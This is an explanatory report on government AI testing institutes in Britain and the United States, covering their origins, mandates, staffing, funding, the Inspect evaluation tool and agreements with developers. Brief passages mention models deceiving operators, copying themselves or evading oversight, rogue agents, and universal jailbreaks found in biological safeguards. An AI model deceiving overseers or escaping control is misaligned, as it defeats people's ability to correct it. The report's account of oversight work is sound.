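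Firms' use of AI fits the theory better. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that, among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

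AI is still at a fairly early stage of economic entrenchment. Most firms could give it up today at a modest cost, whereas refineries could not give up lead so cheaply by the 1970s. Users' habits can form sooner than economic dependence. A government that tried to withdraw a chatbot with hundreds of millions of regular users would meet strong resistance, even if it had made no one more productive.

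AI is spreading much faster inside the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Narayanan replied that handing over tasks is not the same as automating the whole process, and that people will remain a bottleneck because some essential work is hard to specify. He thinks this bottleneck is good for safety, but he would consider regulating a closed loop in which AI systems improve themselves without people.

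Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2026 essay that slow adoption gives the least protection against deliberate misuse. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or redesign a factory, so regulators may have years to respond to changes in office work but only months when a new model makes attacks easier. Because defenders need to prepare first, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "resilience", such as helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has done little of this. They see voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild intervention that could, if done well, give defenders some time to prepare.

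## Why did governments set up testing institutes before passing laws?

In 2023 British ministers did not think they understood frontier models well enough to write sensible laws about them, and most of the people who understood them worked for the developers. The government therefore decided to hire its own researchers to test the models. Rishi Sunak explained the decision in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

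Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations building it. He said they were competing to build the best models quickest and did not always know what their models might become able to do. He did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework", and he thought only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. But he also refused to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute.

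*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, adds that most evaluations of the best models took place inside the leading companies, to no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge that only a government has. ChatGPT had clearly alarmed ministers. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, compared its release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled the West in 1957. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI.

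Ignorance was only one of Sunak's reasons for waiting to regulate. He also said that encouraging innovation was a point of principle, and City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that he gave both reasons when asked about regulation that day. An institute could reduce the government's ignorance, but its test results would not change a general preference for leaving firms alone. Not all firms wanted to be left alone. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* pointed out that companies had been asking for clarity and oversight.

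### The proposal of 2021

The idea of state researchers measuring AI is older than ChatGPT. Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They cite Collingridge for the claim that governments can't keep up with new technologies. This claim describes the pacing problem, but their proposal addresses the information problem.

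Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurements to see what changes. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that several companies' systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They also wanted governments to track research papers, benchmark scores and the computing power that developers use, because more computing power tends to produce a more capable language model.

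"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" (Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021) argued that governments should lead the work of measuring and monitoring AI, so that officials could choose the questions and use the answers directly in making policy. It predicted that if governments did nothing, developers' knowledge advantage would grow until a release surprised policymakers and led to hurried, badly informed laws. Meanwhile, industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests. ChatGPT, released fifteen months later, took policymakers by surprise.

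The institutes test models before release, which Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would mostly have excluded. In a footnote, they rule out privileged access to companies' internal information and say that governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could. Early access is better suited to the Collingridge dilemma, because a body that first sees a model on release day starts learning about it just as people begin to depend on it. But early access also makes governments dependent on developers' consent, which an ordinary customer hardly needs.

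Whittlestone and Clark also worried that a government's measurement body might be poorly connected to decision-makers and so study questions nobody was asking. They recommended starting with small pilot projects that each met a specific policy need.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States had tried something similar half a century earlier. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created an Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology. Like Sunak later, members of Congress distrusted the experts they depended on, but theirs worked for the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money.

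Six senators and six members of the House, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. They could compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents. But the Act forbade the office to run laboratories or test facilities, so its staff and contractors mostly had to analyse what others had already found. The AI institutes, by contrast, can run experiments but generally can't compel developers to provide anything. Experiments are essential for frontier models, because much of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tests the model.

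The office produced about 750 assessments and other papers. Many people found them balanced and authoritative, and they helped shape laws on energy, health care and the environment. Critics complained that the reports took too long to keep up with lawmaking, that some were biased, and that other agencies could do the same work. In 1995, during a wider effort to shrink government, Congress ended the office's funding but never repealed the Act.

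Congress has not properly replaced the Office of Technology Assessment, although it later gave some of the work to its auditors. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget included no money for it. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, argues that federal lawmaking still deals inadequately with advances in science and technology, and has proposed a Congressional Futures Office. The Office of Technology Assessment had legal authority but closed when its funding stopped, which supports the call in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* for Congress to give a technical AI agency adequate funding as well as permanent legal authority.

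### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, is best known for the Bletchley Declaration, in which the countries attending recognised the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate. A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to a separate statement on testing. Britain had invited China to the summit, but China was not part of this group.

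In the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed on the need to rigorously assess new models before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in their own countries. They planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

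Nobody promised to hand over a particular model or delay a release until testers had finished. The emphasis on where developers build a model also gave the United States the leading role, because eight of the ten companies were based there. Other governments would have to rely on American results or persuade American companies to let them test their models.

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, went further on what should happen after a test. The same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which endorsed the new institutes and set out plans to share information about models, develop evaluations together and form an international network. They also left room for regulators by supporting "supervisory bodies" alongside safety institutes in the Seoul Declaration.

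Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds for intolerable risk.

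Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on their own thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks: helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments.

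Thresholds could make an institute's findings much more useful, because the developer decides in advance what it will do about a bad result. But the Seoul commitments left each company to write its own framework and apply it to its own models, even though Sunak had not wanted companies to assess themselves. Governments could comment on the thresholds and test some of the models, but the companies made the final decision.

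### The shared design and its alternatives

The IAPS think-tank study *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for AI safety. Singapore's institute falls outside this first wave but has the same basic design, with mainly voluntary access and no power to regulate.

According to the British founding paper, the institute is "not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Its job is to test systems, conduct research and pass information between governments, companies and the public. A trusted intermediary could be useful because competition law and trade secrets can stop companies from sharing what they know with one another.

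Governments could have chosen other arrangements, alone or in combination:

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | What follows a worrying result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Nothing, unless it agrees to give access | The institute reports it, and others decide what to do | The developer can refuse access or ignore the result |
| Licensing regulator | Get permission before release | The regulator can refuse a licence | Someone has to set a defensible pass mark |
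| Mandatory disclosure | Report its tests and incidents | The government knows, but needs further powers to intervene | Officials need the expertise to check the reports |
| Private auditors | Hire an auditor, by choice or because the law requires it | The contract or the law determines it | The auditor may depend on the developer for income |

In 2023, the difficulty of setting a pass mark for AI models was a serious obstacle to licensing them. The British government admitted that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards worked. A regulator relying on such tests could have approved a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one. The EU did create a regulator, the AI Office, but it doesn't license general-purpose models before release. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* describes the office's mandate as much broader and stronger than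 those of the first institutes.

Private auditors can add testing capacity, and Britain said it wanted to support them. But they generally lack the secret knowledge needed for some national security tests, and an industry may influence the results of assessments it pays for. The Bureau of Mines' work on leaded petrol had the same weakness even though the bureau was a government body, so a state institute also needs independent funding and control over what it publishes.

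Sunak's argument is weakest against mandatory disclosure. Lawmakers don't need to know what a model can do before they require its developer to report test results or let a government scientist examine it. Ignorance is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about how developers must build models, but a poor reason to avoid a law meant to reduce that ignorance. In 1972, Congress gave the overseers of its technology office a similar power to require disclosure.

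### Is better information what Collingridge recommended?

The institutes mainly address the information problem, whereas Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people could correct. The two approaches overlap because a decision is easier to correct when people can quickly discover that it was wrong. A government with its own researchers also reduces the inequality of expertise that Collingridge complained about.

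But a mistake can still be expensive to fix after it is discovered. In the earlier example, mistakenly choosing one large power station cost £1,200 million: £100 million a year in losses for eight years, plus £400 million to put it right. If inspectors cut the eight years to four, the total would fall to £800 million, and the large station would be the better choice on average as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 15%, instead of 9.5%. Even then, a mistake would leave the city £550 million worse off than if it had built ten small stations, partly because inspection doesn't reduce the £400 million cost of putting it right.

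Pre-deployment testing comes closest to what Collingridge wanted, because a developer can still retrain a model or hold it back fairly easily. To keep later corrections easy, governments would need other measures, such as encouraging developers to release a model to small groups first or helping public services avoid dependence on a single supplier. The British institute's founding paper acknowledges that good governance needs more than risk assessment.

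A testing institute does well by Collingridge's standards because a government can expand, redirect or close one more easily than it can rewrite a law that companies have made long-term plans around. Britain made its institute's future funding conditional on a continuing need for it. But a government can close a useful institute just as easily, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

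### Did the institutes give governments a reason to wait?

Gathering information before legislating makes the most sense when the dangers are unfamiliar. The EU's original draft law did not fit ChatGPT, and a British law written in early 2023 might have become outdated in the same way. Any regulator would also need staff who could examine models and argue with developers' engineers, and recruiting them takes time. Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to speed up regulation and to let governments intervene earlier with measures milder than a law.

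In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view of how little people understood AI "overly bleak". He said researchers had already done a great deal to map AI's social and ethical risks and find ways to reduce them. He was right about many existing harms. NIST had documented the uneven performance of facial recognition four years before Sunak spoke, so a law on facial recognition did not have to wait for a study of frontier models. But nobody had comparable evidence on whether the next model would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

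A more political objection is that an institute lets ministers look active while they put off regulation. Sunak presented testing as an alternative to rushing to regulate, and the Institute for Government noted that Britain was active abroad on AI's future risks but regulated lightly at home. New models also arrive so often that ministers can always truthfully say nobody fully understands the latest one. Robert Kehoe's demand for hard facts about lead similarly helped delay regulation.

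The institutes did not necessarily cause the delay. A government that had declared a presumption in favour of innovation might well have passed no law anyway, and without an institute it would also have had no test results. The EU has also shown that a government can write rules and build technical expertise at the same time. An institute becomes an excuse for waiting mainly when ministers never say what evidence would persuade them to act. The British institute's founding paper promised that its work would inform regulation, but named no finding that would lead the government to legislate.

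## How is the UK institute built, staffed and funded?

The UK institute is a research team inside the civil service, with more than 100 technical staff. No Act of Parliament created it, and it cannot compel developers to do anything. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished that department when he became prime minister and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister directly.

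### From taskforce to institute

The OECD traces the institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023 ("foundation model" means a general-purpose AI model). The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. Its jobs were to study the safety of advanced models, find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. On 2 November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute and kept only the safety work. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the other two jobs stayed with policy officials in DSIT. Separating them was sensible, because a team that promotes AI in public services has a reason to hope that tests find nothing wrong. But the separation was only partial, since both groups still answered to the same minister.

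In its founding paper, the UK government made the institute a tester, researcher and go-between rather than a regulator. It set four priorities for the tests:

- whether a model makes it easier to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain a chemical or biological weapon
- whether it harms society, for example through manipulation, biased output or damage to democracy
- how well its safeguards withstand people who try to break them
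- whether it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself

The institute could examine both open-weight and closed models, as well as narrow systems built for a single task if they could do great harm. Its researchers would also study the tests themselves, because testers can easily underestimate a model. A tester who words a question badly may miss an ability that a determined criminal would find.

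Britain had no regulator of frontier model development to receive these findings. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that existing regulators covered the use of AI in their own fields, while the government held back from regulating the development of the most advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate this but had not done so a year later. The paper proposes a flexible regulator that would work from broad principles. Without a regulator, the institute has depended on ministers and developers to act on its findings.

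### The new name and the narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. It has since tested Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro.

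Kyle also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said other DSIT programmes dealt with these issues, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination by AI systems. The institute's remit still included the risk of losing control of AI. In his letter, Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

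The government denied that much had changed, telling Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Fortune (2025) that its focus "from the start has been on security". He may have been right about how the staff had spent their time, but the founding mandate was wider. Its testing priorities included biased output and discrimination, and Sunak had promised work on "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks. It is less clear whether the mandate covered freedom of speech, since the founding paper dealt with disinformation and democracy but did not make speech a separate priority.

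In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the change could leave many harms unaddressed and that it was unclear who would now deal with them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, worried that the government was leaving decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

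The division of labour is defensible because much of the harm from bias arises in a particular use, such as deciding who gets a benefit payment, and a regulator can examine that use without secret knowledge or an unreleased model. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may require both. But a bias in a general-purpose model can carry over into many products built on it, and a programme that supports remedies can't replace a team that regularly tests the leading models, so Birtwistle's question about who would do that work was fair. The harms from bias can also be slow and diffuse, like those of leaded petrol, which people noticed too late.

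The institute continued some social research. In 2025 its staff published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, and the institute agreed to work with Google DeepMind on how AI affects users' emotions and the economy.

A wider remit would not have given the institute the authority it lacks. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that its testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, she asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that a number of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. The institute has never had the power to stop a release, so Dodds's objection applies more to the government's policy than to the quality of the tests.

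### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham's reorganisation put the institute closer to decision-makers. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that Ruth Anderson, a junior minister, confirmed to the Lords that the institute would join the new office.

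Whittlestone and Clark worried in 2021 that a government's measurement team would be poorly connected to decision-makers, and the move could help with that. But it also makes the prime minister's office responsible both for promoting AI and for the body that looks for its dangers. DSIT had both duties too. Because the institute has no legal independence, it relies on ministers not to interfere if it reports something inconvenient.

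Critics mostly feared lost time. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords that any new department takes a year to settle, which he said was equivalent to three generations of frontier models. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face arbitrary reorganisations. That is a serious risk for the institute because it depends mainly on a small group of specialists who have well-paid alternatives.

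Parliament also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute that summer. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July, as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The date it was offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The upheaval may explain the delay. Still, the institute works for ministers, not for the legislature as the American Office of Technology Assessment did, and MPs who want its evidence have to fit into its timetable.

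### Hiring outside the normal rules

By law, the civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. AI specialists are used to faster hiring, and normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, the institute took this problem to the commission, which regulates civil service hiring.

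The law lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. For the institute, the commission tried a new method called "Class Approvals", which let the institute make a small number of appointments within limits on the kinds of role and the way it chose people. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, raised DSIT's allowance as the institute's reporting improved, and has since offered the method to other organisations.

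The Civil Service Commission publishes the more senior appointments, except for names it withholds for confidentiality. Its list for April to September 2025 includes a Head of Testing, appointed for 24 months, and a Head of Alignment, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Secondments, in which another employer lends the institute staff, count as exemptions even when the institute has held an open competition.

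According to Stuart (2024), a letter from the head of the commission to government departments, such exemptions are first approved for up to two years. Short appointments let the institute change direction as the technology changes, but it can also soon lose the knowledge that staff bring. On a two-year appointment, a specialist who spends six months learning to work in government and building a new test has only eighteen months left to use it.

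Pay at the AI Security Institute varies widely. Its job advertisement *Chief Research Officer* offers £230,000 to £240,000 a year. Its advertisement *Director AISI* offers £100,000 to £162,500 for running the whole organisation, so the head of research would earn at least £67,500 more than the director. The official in charge of all AI policy at DSIT could earn up to £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The institute also advertised for a strategy lead who knows how Whitehall works, at £54,415 plus a pension contribution. The government was evidently prepared to break its usual link between rank and pay for scarce scientific skills. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute pays less than the private sector.

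The institute has still recruited well. It started in November 2023 with the Taskforce's research team, which the UK government had spent four months building. According to DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), it has over 100 technical staff, not counting policy specialists and administrators. Senior recruits have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute.

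Hogarth chaired the Taskforce and has stayed on as chair of the institute, which also kept the Taskforce's external advisory board. Ollie Ilott, who had worked in the prime minister's private office, left the job of director to run AI policy at DSIT. Adam Beaumont took over in 2025, and Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026.

Hiring from developers helps with the information problem, because former employees know how companies build and test models. But a small circle of experts could come to dominate both the industry and the body that checks it, a risk Collingridge would have recognised. The risk is greatest with secondments, because a scientist on loan may expect to return to a firm whose models the institute tests. The founding paper welcomed companies' offers to lend staff. The safeguards the Civil Service Commission describes concern fair selection, so the institute would need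 other rules to prevent conflicts of interest, such as keeping secondees away from their employer's models.

### What the institute costs

The government has announced the institute's funding in large sums, without a clear figure for each year.

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 2023 | An initial £100 million for the Taskforce |
| November 2023 | The Taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated every year for the rest of the decade if the institute still needs it |
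| October 2026 | An additional £120 million for the institute |

The November 2023 promise gave staff and developers some reason to expect the institute to last. But a fixed annual sum buys less each year as prices and wages rise, and the amount of testing has grown. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

In the months before the new funding, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and AI uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the £120 million will pay for research, tests of new systems and the development of technical standards. The Treasury did not give a period for this sum, though it gave three years for the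 £23 million it added to a separate AI Economics Institute. The £120 million would come to £40 million a year over three years, or £24 million a year over five.

These amounts are large for a government research team but tiny compared with the AI industry's spending. In the Lords debate in July, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies' spending on AI at about £500 billion in 2026, over four thousand times the new money. The institute doesn't have to match that, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it competes with those companies for staff. Its cash budget may not include all the support it receives. The founding paper promised it priority access to national computing facilities, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025.

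The same Budget funded new bodies with related work, including a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Investigating incidents is a different job from the institute's testing of models beforehand, but both require people who understand how agents behave, so the unit and the institute could end up competing for the same staff.

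### Teams, grants and Inspect

The institute employs both scientists and engineers. According to an early recruitment notice from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, research scientists would lead projects to evaluate models' abilities and safeguards, and research engineers would join every research team to build the tools. The institute now has sets of tests for hacking, chemistry and biology, and alignment. It works with the defence laboratory on research with both civilian and military uses, and with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking. These links give it some of the secret knowledge that private testers lack. It also runs exercises in which officials practise responding to new AI abilities.

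The institute also pays outsiders to do research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Grants can reach researchers who would never join the civil service, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to become a research funder, because it should avoid overstretching its technical staff, its most critical asset. A fund of £5 million carries little risk of this, but choosing well among thousands of proposals would take those staff many days.

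The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. In a hacking test, for example, the task might be to find a password hidden on a practice computer. Inspect passes the task to the model, lets it use the tools the tester has allowed, records each step and checks whether the model found the password. The tester can run the same tasks on another model and compare the scores. Related packages isolate a model from other computers during a test, add material for hacking tests, and help researchers test ways to control an untrustworthy model.

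Inspect partly addresses the lack of a common standard for AI testing, which the government complained about in 2023. Outsiders can read its code and repeat published tests, and small university groups don't have to build their own testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it. But testers using the same software can still get different results if they choose different tasks or give the model different amounts of time. Outsiders also can't repeat tests whose tasks the institute keeps secret for security reasons.

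### Agreements with developers

In 2023, leading companies promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said in the founding paper that it would seek the same for the institute. The government has since put several of these relationships in writing. Computer Weekly reported that Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, along with the institute's new name. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere have also signed memorandums of understanding with the government. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, says that all three agreements include commitments to work with the institute.

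Under a November 2025 agreement, the institute and Google DeepMind plan to share data and publish joint research on subjects such as monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning, people could use it to spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

Beaumont says developers keep cooperating because the institute's tests are rigorous, repeatable and based on real risks. Developers also want to learn about weaknesses in their models before criminals exploit them. In 2025 the institute's staff worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in the companies' biological safeguards, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's refusals on a wide range of requests. The incentive to cooperate is strong as long as developers can fix such problems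 cheaply, but it would be weaker if the only way to remove a danger was to delay a profitable model.

The memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere also cover more than testing. A minister who wants a company's investment or help with public services may be reluctant to press it for access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute would need legislation to compel access. The developers' goodwill is not always enough either, because most of the leading ones are American and answer to their own government first. In September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access.

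## How was the US institute built, and what has become of it?

The US institute is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, and no statute protects it. It tests models made by some of the world's richest companies on a budget of about $10 million a year. It has had three names since 2023. In 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days, officials stopped the institute from publishing its reviews of models, and some of its staff began reporting informally to a White House office.

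### Inside a measurement agency

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In it he asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and to report on those with potential military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). He also told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. Two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in a speech in London.

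*National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a comparison by the financial think tank OMFIF, dates the institute's launch to February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser from Biden's White House, became its first director that month. The institute was meant to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests. Its May 2024 strategy paper set the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practices and supporting the organisations that would use them.

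NIST suited this work because it had tested facial recognition systems and doesn't regulate AI companies. A developer could show it an unreleased model without giving evidence to a body that might fine it. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote in June 2026 that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for leading developers (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). OpenAI called for the institute to be strengthened that same month. This trust helps the institute get access to models, but companies also have less to fear from a tester that cannot stop a release.

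The institute has no such power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. NIST also works slowly, because it normally publishes a draft, collects comments and revises it. In January 2025, more than a year after Harris's announcement, the institute was on the second public draft of its guidelines for managing the misuse of models. Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful American product.

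NIST also set up a consortium of outside organisations to advise on the work. Its membership grew from more than 200 to over 280, including the main developers, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki with machine-written summaries. This was a cheap way for a small office to get expertise, but it let companies help design the tests of their own products. A consortium still exists, and in 2026 one of its task groups commented on guidance about containing AI agents.

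### Five developers and ten million dollars

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It soon tested one of Anthropic's models jointly with the UK institute. The agreements were voluntary but survived the change of president. In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute also said it had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The Commerce Department then deleted the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

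The number of companies rose from two to five, but Congress did not increase the institute's budget. It provided $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the institute's real funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Estimates of the gap with Britain therefore differ. The Associated Press compares the $10 million with a British budget about eight times as large, while Transformer counts the loan and finds the British budget almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

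The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff as the US institute. If each US employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the US institute could use more money. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested attracting them for temporary "tours of duty".

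The institute has nevertheless hired well. Transformer reports that people in Washington regard its technical staff as among the strongest there, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But the published safety reports on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US institute with none. Funding probably explains part of the difference, although the reports may omit some of what the US institute told the developers.

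### The mission of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it separately to carry out NIST's work. Its staff still expected heavy cuts. In February, Axios reported that people at NIST were preparing to lose 497 jobs across the agency (*US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*). Kelly left that month, and the institute did not take part in the Paris AI summit.

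At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the title and left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Within days the administration had dropped the word, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", though the institute had never regulated anyone. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him describing a place where companies could have a model checked, and adding, "we're not going to regulate it".

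| | Founding mission | Mission since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Voluntary standards, with American "dominance" of international ones |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Ways to authenticate and detect it | No mention |
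| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rivals' models, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Growing cooperation on safety tests | Resist foreign rules that burden American technology |

Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission. He was largely right about testing, since the institute kept its voluntary agreements and its work on the most dangerous abilities. But it lost its explicit concern with individual rights, much as the UK institute had lost its work on bias four months earlier. It also gained a duty to defend American technology abroad, which gives it a reason to prefer reassuring results about American models.

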